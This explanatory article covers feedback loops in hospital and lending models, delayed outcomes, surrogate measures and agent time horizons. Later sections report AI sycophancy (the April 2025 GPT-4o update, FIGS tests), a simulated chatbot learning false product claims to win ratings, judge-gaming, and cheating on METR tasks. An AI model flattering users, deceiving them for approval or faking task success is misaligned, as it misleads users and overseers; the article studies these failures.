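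Retraining on these records can harm patients. The retrained model gives the same kind of patient a 20 per cent risk. If staff treat only patients whose estimated risk is above 30 per cent, they stop treating this group. Then 40 in 100 of these patients develop low blood pressure, and the next retraining puts the estimate back to 40 per cent. The estimate keeps alternating between the two values, as in the cut-off example of Perdomo and colleagues, and the hospital withholds an effective treatment in every other round. Successful treatment would also lower the calibration slope of a live warning system like the one Kopanitsa followed, so a falling slope alone does not show that a model has become worse.

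The opposite loop makes a harmful forecast look right. Balcarcel and colleagues imagine a hospital that offers ECMO, a machine that oxygenates the blood outside the body, only to patients with at least a 10 per cent chance of survival. A model trained on data from 2015 to 2020 gives a patient with severe lung failure and an earlier stem-cell transplant a 9 per cent chance. Doctors therefore withhold ECMO and the patient dies. After five years of such decisions, the hospital retrains the model, which now gives these patients no chance. ECMO may have improved since 2020, but the hospital has not used it on such patients, so its data cannot show whether more of them would now survive.

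The retrained model is at a stable point. It predicts death, so doctors withhold the machine and the patients die, and further retraining changes nothing. Its predictions for these patients are perfectly calibrated, although some of them might have lived with it. A stable model can even make the worst possible forecasts. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which retraining converges to a model with the highest performative risk when the sensitivity is between half of γ/β and γ/β.

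### One hospital model after another

Akhil Vaid and colleagues simulated these effects on real admissions in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care Settings* (2023). They used 130,000 critical care admissions from two hospital systems, Mount Sinai in New York and Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston, according to Belli (2023), in *Study evaluates the effectiveness of predictive AI in healthcare settings, identifies shortcomings*. The models predicted death and acute kidney injury, and the simulation covered three situations:

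- A hospital retrains a model after staff have acted on its predictions.
- A hospital builds a new model after staff have been using a different one.
- A hospital uses two models at the same time, and acting on one changes the outcomes that the other predicts.

HealthDay's *No universally effective model updating approach available in ICU setting* (2023) reports that a model for predicting death in intensive care lost between 9 and 39 per cent of its specificity after retraining. Specificity here is the share of survivors whom the model correctly leaves unflagged, so a loss means more false alarms. A likely mechanism is that treatment saves some patients who had all the signs of dying, and who are then recorded as survivors in the new training data. The signs then distinguish survivors from non-survivors less well, so a model that must still catch most of the deaths has to flag more people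 who will live.

No method of updating the models preserved performance in every situation. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) notes that the damage can also spread between models. A kidney model that works well can spoil the training data for a mortality model built by another team, and that team would find nothing wrong with its own code or patients.

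In Perth, by contrast, regular retraining cut the error in bed forecasts. Both findings can be right, because the Perth study left out the effect of predictions on care and Vaid and colleagues included it. The size of this effect in a real hospital depends on how often staff follow the predictions and how well the treatment works, and a simulation has to assume values for both.

### A fair rule that lowers credit scores

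Decisions can change people as well as records. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, asked what happens to a disadvantaged group's credit scores after a bank adopts a fairness rule. They compared three policies:

- *Profit maximisation* approves everyone on whom the bank expects to make money.
- *Demographic parity* approves the same share of applicants in each group.
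- *Equal opportunity* approves the same share of each group's creditworthy applicants, meaning those who would repay.

Liu and colleagues assumed that repaying a loan raises a borrower's score by 75 points and defaulting lowers it by 150. For a borrower who repays with probability ρ, the expected change is

75ρ − 150(1 − ρ)

The expected change in a borrower's score is zero when ρ, the chance of repayment, is two thirds. A borrower with an 80 per cent chance of repaying gains 30 points on average, while one with a 50 per cent chance loses 37.5. The change in a group's average score is the sum of these expected changes over everyone the bank approves, divided by the size of the group. As the bank approves more of the group, the average score first rises, then falls, eventually below where it began.

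The bank needs a higher repayment probability to break even than the borrower does. If a default costs the bank four times what a repaid loan earns, that probability must be at least 80 per cent. A bank that only maximises profit therefore stops lending well before its loans start to lower borrowers' scores on average. Demographic parity, which requires equal approval rates across groups, can make the bank lend beyond that point, especially when the disadvantaged group is small and the shared approval rate is close to the one the bank would otherwise choose for the majority.

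Liu and colleagues tested three lending policies on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, modelling a population that was 18 per cent black and 82 per cent white. When a default cost the bank four times its profit on a good loan, demographic parity, which equalises approval rates between groups, lowered the black group's expected average score, while profit maximisation and equal opportunity did not. When a default cost ten times the profit, none of the policies lowered it, because the bank approved fewer people overall.

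The argument depends on the bank judging applicants accurately. If the bank systematically underestimates a group's ability to repay, it approves too few of its members, and a rule that raises approvals is less likely to cause harm. Liu and colleagues also assumed that a rejection leaves a person's score unchanged, so someone who loses a house or business because of a refused loan would count as unharmed.

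### What happens after many rounds

Liu and colleagues followed one round of lending. D'Amour and colleagues extended the problem to many rounds in *Fairness Is Not Static* (2020), using a simulator described in *ML-fairness-gym* (Srinivasan, 2020). In each round, a simulated bank accepts or rejects applicants, borrowers repay or default, and these outcomes change the borrowers' scores before the next round.

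The equal opportunity rule had not lowered the black group's expected score in Liu and colleagues' data. But over many simulated rounds, it lowered the disadvantaged group's scores more than the other group's, and left a wider gap between the groups than profit maximisation did. It also gave the disadvantaged group many more loans. Whether the rule helped that group therefore depends on whether one counts credit scores or access to credit, and the two measures diverged further as the simulation went on.

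D'Amour and colleagues also found that a bank can satisfy equal opportunity in every round and violate it over the whole period. Suppose it approves 40 per cent of creditworthy applicants in a cautious year and 80 per cent in a generous one, with no difference between the groups:

| | Cautious year | Generous year | Both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 40 of 100 | 240 of 300 | 280 of 400 (70%) |
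| Group B | 120 of 300 | 80 of 100 | 200 of 400 (50%) |

Most of group B's creditworthy members applied in the cautious year, so fewer of them got loans overall. An auditor who checked each year separately would find nothing wrong.

A regulator who checks early might also stop a policy that would have worked. *Designing Long-term Group Fair Policies in Dynamical Systems* (2023) simulates a lending policy under which two groups end up with similar rates of lending and repayment, after large differences in the first 20 steps. Groups that reach equality may not stay equal. In the mathematical model of *Fixed Points and Stochastic Meritocracies* (2025), chance alone pushes equally placed groups apart for a time, and a very small advantage for one group can keep them apart permanently.

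*Simulating Eutopia* (2026) finds worse results for equal opportunity in a newer lending simulator. Policies with that objective left between a fifth and a quarter of each group without any loans, and the disadvantaged group's access to credit declined throughout. The groups stayed equal over the whole period only under an objective that defined fairness by people's outcomes instead of the bank's decisions. The equal opportunity results seem to conflict with the earlier finding that this objective gave the disadvantaged group more loans, but the simulations differ in how the bank learns and how people respond.

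Because of these disagreements, simulations can show that a verdict from one round can reverse later, but not whether it will do so for a particular bank. Creager (2019) observed that papers in this field tend to propose a model of how some domain changes, find unfairness in a standard policy and then offer a fairer one. *FairSense* (2025), which simulates lending, opioid risk scores and predictive policing, takes its assumptions from earlier studies and treats the results as "what-if" analysis. A bank could use such a tool to find which assumptions change the result, and then measure those in its own market.

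### Remedies and what they cost

The most direct remedy is to keep some cases that the model does not influence. A bank can approve a small random sample of the applicants it would normally reject and learn whether they repay. Suppose it approves 1,000 people who each have a 70 per cent chance of repaying, and that it earns one unit on a good loan and loses four on a default. It would expect to gain 700 units and lose 1,200, for a net loss of 500. Under Liu and colleagues' assumptions, these borrowers' credit scores would rise by 7.5 points on average. Borrowers with low enough odds of repaying would lose points on average, so the experiment could harm borrowers as well as the bank.

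In a hospital, the equivalent is to leave some patients without the model's warnings, which is hard to justify once the warnings are known to save lives, but easier before then. Balcarcel and colleagues recommend cluster-randomised trials, which assign whole units, teams or hospitals at random to work with or without the model. Randomising individual patients would make the comparison less reliable, because a doctor who sees warnings for half the ward may start to watch the other half more closely. If the software also scores patients in the comparison units but hides the scores from staff, the hospital can check the forecasts against outcomes that the forecasts did not affect.

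Such trials are expensive and can take years, by which time the patients, the treatments and the model may all have changed. Their results may also not apply to other hospitals. The trials are therefore better suited to deciding whether to adopt a model than to checking every update.

When a trial is impractical, a hospital can use a causal model instead. An ordinary model estimates what will happen to a patient under the care doctors usually give, whereas a causal model can estimate what would happen under a specified treatment or no treatment. This is called a *prediction under intervention*, and one way to make it is inverse probability weighting. If doctors treated 80 of 100 similar patients, this method counts each of the 20 untreated patients five times so that they represent all 100. The hospital can then estimate the risk without treatment even though it treats most high-risk patients.

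This method fails if doctors chose whom to treat for reasons missing from the records, such as how ill a patient looked. It also fails if nobody in a group received one of the treatments. In the ECMO example, the hospital had stopped giving the machine to transplant patients, so nobody could estimate from its recent records, however they were weighted, how many of these patients the machine would have saved. A hospital that plans to rely on causal models therefore has to keep some variation in treatment, or use data from hospitals where treatment varies.

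Keeping a record of the model's influence takes fewer resources. In Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*, Vaid recommends that hospitals track the people affected by predictions. Balcarcel and colleagues also propose measuring how often staff follow the model's advice. If the model's accuracy falls while staff follow its advice closely, the cause may be successful treatment. If staff mostly ignore the advice, the hospital should look for drift or a fault in the data. These records cannot prove either explanation, but without them a later analyst cannot separate treated from untreated cases.

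For lending, Liu and colleagues suggest that the bank instead maximise the disadvantaged group's expected score within a set limit on lost profit. Weber, Metevier and colleagues (2022), in *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees*, offer an algorithm that keeps the probability of returning a policy with unfair long-term effects below a limit the user chooses. Both approaches need good information about how decisions change people's lives. *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* (2024) explains that methods like Weber and colleagues' estimate these changes from data collected after the decisions, so someone has to make decisions and wait for their effects before the guarantee is of much use.

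Recent theory suggests that no method removes this problem completely. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) proved limits on how well a model's results for the people it has already affected carry over to everyone else. In the worst case, the people in the sample behave as the model predicted while the wider population does the opposite, so the model looks accurate until it is used more widely. They also found that retraining on data the model has distorted can improve the guarantees, but that there is a basic trade-off between changing the world through predictions and learning from it. They illustrate their results with data on using predictions to assign people to job training. If an employment office sends everyone with poor predicted prospects on a course, it may help many of them, but it can no longer observe who would have found work without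 one.

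## Why are distant results hard to predict and slow to learn from?

Distant results would be hard to predict even without drift or feedback loops, because their early signs are faint. They are also slow to learn from, because no one can check a prediction until the result arrives. The relevant horizon is therefore the delay between a decision and its result.

### Early signs of kidney injury

Acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, affects roughly 10 to 20 per cent of adults in hospital. In *Deep learning models for acute kidney injury prediction*, Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026) tried to predict it from 51 routinely recorded items, mostly laboratory results. They used data from 157,323 admissions: 83,085 at the Korean hospital where they developed their models, 68,615 at another Korean hospital, and 5,623 in intensive care in Boston.

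They trained five types of model in three versions each. The onset version learned from data up to the moment the injury began, while the other two learned only from data up to 48 or 72 hours before it. In a conventional test, which scores each patient once, a model called the ITE-Transformer had these AUROCs:

| Version | Development hospital | Other Korean hospital | Boston |
|---|---|---|---|
| Onset | 0.924 | 0.912 | 0.962 |
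| 48 hours | 0.907 | 0.822 | 0.900 |
| 72 hours | 0.901 | 0.776 | 0.713 |

At the development hospital, the 72-hour version ranked patients almost as well as the onset version. Its weakness became obvious only at other hospitals.

Lee and colleagues then simulated continuous monitoring by running every version at 12-hour intervals, from 72 hours before the injury until it began. A useful warning system should rank patients better as evidence accumulates. The onset versions did so in all 15 combinations of model and hospital, compared with nine for the 48-hour versions and seven for the 72-hour versions. In Boston, the ITE-Transformer's onset version improved from 0.732 to 0.981, while its 72-hour version stayed between 0.681 and 0.695. So the onset version was better even at 72 hours, the distance the other version was built for. The 72-hour version of another model fell from 0.738 to 0.513,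 close to chance, as the injury approached.

Lee and colleagues suggest that serious damage begins about 48 hours before diagnosis, so a model trained on earlier data has little real signal to learn from and may pick up incidental patterns that don't hold elsewhere. The onset version learns the whole course of the illness and can recognise its first stages.

The onset version also had an easier task. Doctors diagnose the injury partly from creatinine, a substance measured in routine blood tests, so data from onset probably nearly contain the diagnosis. Lee and colleagues also used old records and excluded patients whose injury began early in their stay. Even so, across the three hospitals, the onset version's AUROC was 0.95 to 0.98 at onset but only 0.73 to 0.81 72 hours ahead, so better training did not make up for the missing evidence.

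### What a year's delay costs

Faint signals matter less if mistakes come to light quickly. Take a lender whose borrowers have defaulted within the first year at a rate of 5 per cent, and suppose that the rate among new borrowers rises to 7 per cent. The lender wants an 80 per cent chance of noticing the rise, and accepts a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed. The number of loans with known outcomes that it needs is approximately

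n = [(1.645 √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

where p₀ is the old rate and p₁ the new one. With 0.05 and 0.07, n is about 820. At 50 loans a week, the lender needs just over 16 weeks to make that many loans and another 52 to learn how the last of them turned out. By then 68 weeks have passed and it has made about 3,400 loans, with roughly 70 more defaults than it expected.

In general, the lender waits n/r + D weeks, where n is the number of loans it needs, r is the number it makes per week and D is the delay in weeks before the results arrive. A lender ten times as large makes 820 loans in less than two weeks, but it must then wait a year for the results, and by then it has made about 26,800 loans. If results came within a week, as they might for stolen cards, the smaller lender would wait only 17 weeks and make 870 decisions in that time. Smaller changes take longer to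 notice. With a year's delay, the smaller lender would need results from about 3,100 loans to detect a rise from 5 to 6 per cent, which would take 114 weeks.

Checking the loans at six months may not give the lender an answer any sooner than waiting for the full first-year results. If 40 per cent of first-year defaults have happened by then, the lender has to distinguish a default rate of 2 per cent from one of 2.8 per cent, which takes about 2,130 loans. Making that many loans takes 43 weeks, and the last of them take another 26 to reach six months, so the lender still waits 69 weeks.

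These figures are optimistic because they assume the lender knows when the rate changed. If it doesn't, older and safer loans will dilute the evidence. The lender could test every week instead, but it would need a stricter threshold to keep false alarms at 5 per cent overall.

### Results that never arrive

A lender never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid, however long it waits. Researchers call this the problem of *selective labels*, where a label is the known outcome of a case. According to *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), Lakkaraju and colleagues formalised it for machine learning in 2017, but medical statisticians had long studied a closely related problem, verification bias. If doctors order a definitive test only for patients who already look ill, they can't tell how many of the others have the disease.

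Suppose the lender approves 700 of 1,000 applicants and 35 of them default. The lender's records would be the same however many of the 300 refused applicants would have defaulted if approved, so the default rate for all applicants could be anywhere from 3.5 to 33.5 per cent. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites research in which tests on approved applicants systematically misrepresented how accurate and fair lending models were for all applicants.

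Selective labels also hide wrong refusals more than wrong approvals. The lender sees every bad loan it makes, but it can't see which of the applicants it refused would have repaid. If its staff correct only the mistakes they can see, they will tend to make the model stricter.

Lenders often use *reject inference*, which *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) describes as estimating the missing outcomes of refused applicants. One way is to give extra weight to approved applicants who resemble the refused ones, but as with the weighting of hospital patients, this fails if no approved applicants resemble them. A lender that refuses everyone above a fixed level of risk has to extrapolate from safe applicants to risky ones, and has no outcomes to check the result against.

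In *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018), De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova argue that standard corrections often fail even when the records contain everything relevant. They propose filling some of the gaps using cases that experts decide consistently. This is reasonable when the experts are right, but experts can agree on a mistake, as the doctors in the ECMO example may have done.

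Disagreement between decision-makers can be more useful. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) uses the fact that one loan officer may approve an applicant whom another would refuse. If the bank assigns cases to officers at random, the lenient officer's loans show whether some of the applicants the strict officer refused would have repaid. They provide no information about applicants whom every officer would refuse. A bank that replaces twenty officers with one model loses this source of information unless it approves some applicants at random.

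### Combining early measures

When a result takes years to arrive, researchers can use an early proxy, called a *surrogate*. Cancer researchers, for example, use tumour size as a surrogate for survival. In *The Surrogate Index*, Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025) combine several early measures to estimate the long-run effect of an intervention.

Their method needs two sets of data. An experiment records who received the treatment and what the early measures were, but not the long-run outcome. Older records contain the early measures and the long-run outcome, but not who received the treatment. The analyst then takes three steps:

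1. Use the older records to estimate the average long-run outcome for people with given early measures and background characteristics. This estimate is the surrogate index.
2. Calculate the index for everyone in the experiment.
3. Subtract the control group's average index from the treatment group's.

Suppose that a lender sends payment reminders to a random half of its new borrowers. In its older records, 20 per cent of borrowers who missed a payment in their first three months went on to default, compared with 4 per cent of the others. If the reminders cut the share of borrowers who miss an early payment from 15 to 10 per cent, the lender would predict a fall in defaults of 0.8 percentage points, which is 5 per cent of the 16-point gap between the two default rates.

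The key assumption, *surrogacy*, is that the treatment affects the long-run outcome only through the early measures. It fails if some borrowers respond to a reminder by taking out an expensive loan elsewhere. They pay on time at first and default later, so the index counts them as successes. The method also assumes *comparability*, meaning that people with the same early measures and background have the same distribution of long-run outcomes in the older records as in the experiment. In other words, it assumes no concept drift between the two. Finally, the experiment must assign the treatment at random, or in a way the analyst can adjust for.

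Athey and colleagues tested the method on GAIN, a Californian programme of the 1980s that helped welfare recipients find work. In Riverside County, the experiment had 4,405 people in the programme and 1,040 in a control group, and the records followed them for 36 quarters, or nine years. Over that period the programme raised average employment by 6.4 percentage points. Athey and colleagues set aside Riverside's long-run results and tried to recover this figure, using 13,725 people in three other places as their older records:

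| Quarters of early results used | Effect averaged over those quarters (points) | Surrogate index estimate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |

After six quarters, the surrogate index came close to the nine-year result, while the simple average was far too high because the programme's effect was large at first and then faded.

Athey and colleagues also used the full nine years of data to check their assumptions. Surrogacy clearly failed with one quarter of early results, but with six quarters, the early measures explained almost all of the treatment's effect. Comparability failed even with six quarters, since employment in Riverside was about 1.1 points lower than it was elsewhere for people with the same early measures. The estimate was still good, perhaps because a gap that is the same for treated and untreated people disappears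 when the analyst subtracts one group's average from the other's.

An analyst working in 1990 could not have made these checks. The analyst could have tested whether the first three quarters of results predicted the sixth, but not whether the first six predicted the thirty-sixth. With only three quarters of results, the index would have put the effect a third too low. Without the surrogacy assumption, six quarters of data are consistent with any effect from −18.6 to +12.4 points.

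Athey and colleagues therefore propose a library of indices that have matched long-run results in past studies. Such a library would be most useful for another, similar job programme. Nobody yet has the long-run records needed to build an index for a new type of automated system.

### Advertisements that users learn to ignore

Websites often choose between two designs with an A/B test, which shows each design to a random group of users and compares the results. Many such tests last only days or weeks. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes how short tests can mislead a company about advertising on Google's search pages. Showing more ads may raise revenue in a short test, but users who see many poor ads gradually learn to ignore them, which the paper calls *ads blindness*.

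Suppose that extra ads raise the number of clicks by 10 per cent at first, but that users eventually become 12 per cent less likely to click on any ad, with half of that change complete after six weeks. At the end of a two-week test, clicks are still about 7 per cent higher than before, but in the long run they are about 3 per cent lower. Early clicks are a poor surrogate for long-run clicks because the extra ads also change users' habits, which have changed little when the test ends.

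Running the test for longer is not enough to measure users' learning, because the season and other changes to the site can alter the immediate effect of the ads by more than learning does. Hohnhold and colleagues therefore showed both groups the same ads after the main test, so any difference in clicking had to come from what the groups had seen before. To measure learning while the test was still running, they also drew a fresh random sample of browsers each day and showed it the new design for that day only. Comparing each day's sample with the group that had seen the design since the test began isolated what that group had learned so far.

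A typical study took about three months, so even Google had few results from which to build a forecasting model. The model it built uses short-term measures to predict the long-term effect. *Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) reports that the relevance of earlier ads and the quality of the pages they led to determined how users' behaviour changed. Hohnhold and colleagues found the effects of changes to the page's design much harder to predict than those of changes to the ads. Google reduced the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years, with what they call a positive business impact, though this is the company's account of its own decision.

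### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A longer test might not have prevented OpenAI's mistake with GPT-4o, a language model used in its chatbot ChatGPT. On 24 and 25 April 2025, the company released an update that made the model noticeably more *sycophantic*, meaning inclined to flatter users and agree with them regardless of the facts. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

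OpenAI trains its models partly by rewarding responses that score well on several signals, such as correctness and safety. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had each looked beneficial separately, but together weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy.

Before release, OpenAI's standard evaluations looked fine, and the small group of users in its A/B test seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy in its release process and trusted the users' response instead. Two days after the release was complete, it was clear that the model was behaving badly. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day.

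In Google's case, the right measure changed too slowly for a short test. OpenAI also used the wrong measure, since a user can enjoy a flattering answer for months without learning that it was bad advice. The harm may appear outside the conversation, where a thumbs-up button doesn't record it. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* that 11 language models affirmed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did. In experiments with 2,405 participants, a single conversation with a sycophantic model made people less willing to take responsibility for their part in a conflict.

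OpenAI said it was adding sycophancy evaluations to its release process and would treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release, even if A/B tests looked good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and to let volunteers try some models early. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company admitted focusing too much on short-term feedback and said it would give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction.

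### Does later feedback help?

*RLHS* (2025), published a few months before the GPT-4o update, supports the idea of asking users later. In its simulated marketplace, a chatbot learned from customers' ratings. When customers rated it immediately, their satisfaction rose during training while the real value they got from their purchases fell below zero. The chatbot had learned to make false claims, for instance that a product had 8K resolution. When customers rated it after seeing simulated consequences, it told them what the product lacked and they did better. However, the quality of a simulated purchase becomes clear quickly, while the effects of advice about a marriage or a career are much harder to simulate, and an inaccurate simulation would train the model on the wrong result.

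*SWAY* (Bhalla and Gligorić, 2026) tested whether instructions could reduce sycophancy in six models. Telling the models not to be sycophantic helped only moderately and sometimes made matters worse. Asking them to consider what they would answer if the user had suggested the opposite brought sycophancy close to zero, and the models still responded to genuine evidence.

Short tests can miss sycophancy, though, because users keep pressing. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) tested eight current models in conversations of five user messages and five replies, with another language model playing the user. Sycophancy rates ranged from 26 per cent of scenarios (xAI's Grok 4.6) to 64 per cent (Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash). Of the failures that the automated judge cited, 94 per cent came after the first reply, so a test with a single question would have missed nearly all of them. Because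 *FIGS* deliberately used difficult scenarios, its rates are useful for comparing models but do not show how often sycophancy occurs in ordinary use.

Instructions to put accuracy first cut the rate of sycophancy from 27 to 3 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and from 64 to 7 per cent for Gemini. They also made the models worse at acknowledging users' feelings. In scenarios that tested this, Gemini's failure rate rose from 5.5 to 42 per cent and Astra's from 1 to 15.5 per cent. More balanced instructions cut sycophancy by about half or more in four models without this drawback, but Pulipaka and colleagues had tuned them to their own scoring rules, so the instructions may work less well elsewhere.

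They also write that no one has yet established how to remove sycophancy in training. They advise developers against using their judge as a reward, since a model could learn to satisfy the judge instead of the user. Memory may add to the difficulty. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that any component that lets an agent adapt to a user can also let sycophancy accumulate. FIGS doesn't cover relationships that span many sessions, so it can't measure the long-term satisfaction that OpenAI promised to weight more heavily.

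## Why do tasks with many steps fail more often?

Tasks with a long horizon, meaning many steps, can reveal failures that a short test misses, because each step is another chance to go wrong. The long conversations in the FIGS tests are an example of such tasks.

If a task needs all H of its steps to succeed, and each step succeeds independently with probability r, the task succeeds with probability r^H. An agent that gets 99 per cent of its steps right completes 37 per cent of 100-step tasks. An agent that gets 99.9 per cent right completes 90 per cent of them.

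The steps in a real task are rarely independent. Suppose the bank's loan agent makes an error on 1 per cent of its steps but later repairs four out of five of these errors. Only 0.2 per cent of steps then leave a lasting error, and the chance of success over 100 steps rises from 37 to 82 per cent. But an early error can also make later ones more likely. If the agent reads a monthly salary as a weekly one, the applicant's income will be unlike almost anything in its training data, and the agent may handle the remaining steps badly too.

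### When errors grow with the square of the steps

This second effect can be large in imitation learning, where a system learns by copying an expert's recorded actions. Ross and Bagnell proved in 2010 that an imitator's total error can grow with the square of the number of steps.

Suppose a driving system errs on a fraction ε of steps while it is in situations the expert also met, but after its first error it leaves the road and gets every later step wrong. An error at step 1 of T then costs T wrong steps, an error at step 2 costs T − 1, and so on. When εT is small, the expected total is roughly

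ε × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) ≈ εT²/2

In the worst case, a system with ε at 0.1 per cent makes on average about 5 errors in 100 steps and about 19 in 200. If its errors were independent, it would average 0.1 and 0.2. A system that can recover from its mistakes does much better.

An imitator often can't steer back onto the road because the expert seldom left it, so the recordings contain few examples of returning. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proposed a corrective form of training called DAgger in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010). *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) describes how, in this kind of training, the learner acts for itself and asks the expert for advice as it goes. Developers add the expert's answers to the training data, retrain the system and repeat. The data then cover the situations the system's own mistakes create.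 If the system learns to recover from an error within three steps, it makes about 0.3 wrong steps in 100 and 0.6 in 200, so the total grows only in proportion to the length of the task.

However, this method requires an expert to be available throughout training. Loan officers would have to supply good examples of finished applications and also correct partly completed ones on which the loan agent had already made mistakes.

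### METR's time horizon and the half-life model

Steps are hard to count because one agent may do with a single command what another does with ten. METR avoids this problem by measuring a task's length as the time a skilled human needs to complete it. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour horizon does not mean the agent can work alone for two hours, and that agents usually finish the tasks they complete several times faster than people. A thousand separate one-hour problems do not make a thousand-hour task, since many agents could divide them.

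METR runs each model several times on a suite of mostly software tasks and fits the curve

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where p(t) is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls. The 80% horizon is then h × (1/4)^(1/β).

Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simpler curve. He assumed a constant *hazard*, meaning that an agent which has not yet failed is equally likely to fail in each further minute of human time. Success then decays like a radioactive substance with half-life h:

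p(t) = 2^(−t/h)

If an agent's risk of failing stays constant throughout a task, doubling the task's length squares the agent's chance of success. An agent with a 50 per cent chance of completing one day's work would then have a 25 per cent chance of completing two days' work. The task length at which it succeeds 80 per cent of the time would always be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or 0.322, times the length at which it succeeds 50 per cent of the time. Ord thought the resulting exponential curve fitted METR's early data about as well as METR's own curve, and took this as indirect evidence that long tasks are chains of subtasks and that agents recover poorly from mistakes.

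For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which has a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, the half-life model predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, and METR measured 15. The half-life model was much less accurate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 289 minutes on METR's original suite, which implies an 80% horizon of 93 minutes. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported a measured value of 27 minutes.

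Newer estimates reduce the discrepancy but do not remove it. METR enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks in January 2026, and in March it corrected a fitting mistake that had generally lowered the 80% horizons. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives the following values from METR's data file, as read on 6 October 2026. The predictions come from applying Ord's ratio to the 50% horizons.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon predicted by the half-life model | 80% horizon measured (95% interval) |
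|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours | 95 min | 49 min (21–105) |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours | 114 min | 66 min (32–132) |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 hours | 110 min | 54 min (24–109) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 hours | 124 min | 90 min (52–159) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours | 232 min | 70 min (27–170) |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 17.4 hours | 336 min | 186 min (96–402) |

All six measured values are below the predictions, although four of the predictions lie within the measured intervals. The models attempted the same tasks, so the six shortfalls are not independent evidence. METR also considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and it had not published horizons for several later models.

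### Why the 80% horizon is so short

Some of the shortfall probably comes from how METR fits the curve. Models occasionally fail very easy tasks, and the fitting procedure responds by making the whole curve shallower (METR, March 2026). When METR changed every result on tasks under 15 minutes to a success, Opus 4.6's 80% horizon nearly doubled to over two hours, while its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Errors in the estimated human times also tend to lower the 80% horizon. Cheating may contribute as well, because false successes on long tasks make the curve shallower. Metavert cites a METR report in which reviewers judged at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks over eight hours to be illegitimate.

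Differences between individual models deserve even less weight. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 26 models and found that a single slope for all the models predicted unseen results better than a separate slope for each. With a single slope, the ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon is the same for every model. They also found that tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for the models than tasks that take two minutes. An 80% horizon in that range, such as Opus 4.5's original 27 minutes, can therefore change a lot when the success rate changes a little.

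Another explanation is that the hazard falls as a task goes on. Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which has an extra parameter, k. The hazard is constant when k is 1, falls when k is below 1 and rises when k is above 1. Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* reports that Hamilton's estimates of k were below 1 for every model and clustered around 0.6, compared with 0.37 for people. When k is 0.6, the 80% horizon is 0.15 of the 50% horizon. Opus 4.5's revised 50% horizon is 4.9 hours, so its predicted 80% horizon is about 44 minutes, close to the measured 49. Ord stopped assuming a constant hazard because of this analysis.

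However, a mixture of easy and hard tasks would produce the same pattern. Suppose that, for some agent, half the tasks of every length have a half-life of 20 minutes and the other half have a half-life of 1,000 minutes. The hazard is constant within every task, but the agent's 50% horizon is 83 minutes and its 80% horizon is 14 minutes, a ratio of 0.17. The hard tasks account for most of the failures at short lengths, and the easy ones for nearly all the successes at long lengths. METR's results contain such a mixture. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

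Ord raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025, and Zhao (2026) proved it in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*. If a model's success follows METR's curve and its 80% horizon is at most a quarter of its 50% horizon, as in every row of the table, the hazard within each task could be falling, constant or rising, and measuring the same curve better would not show which.

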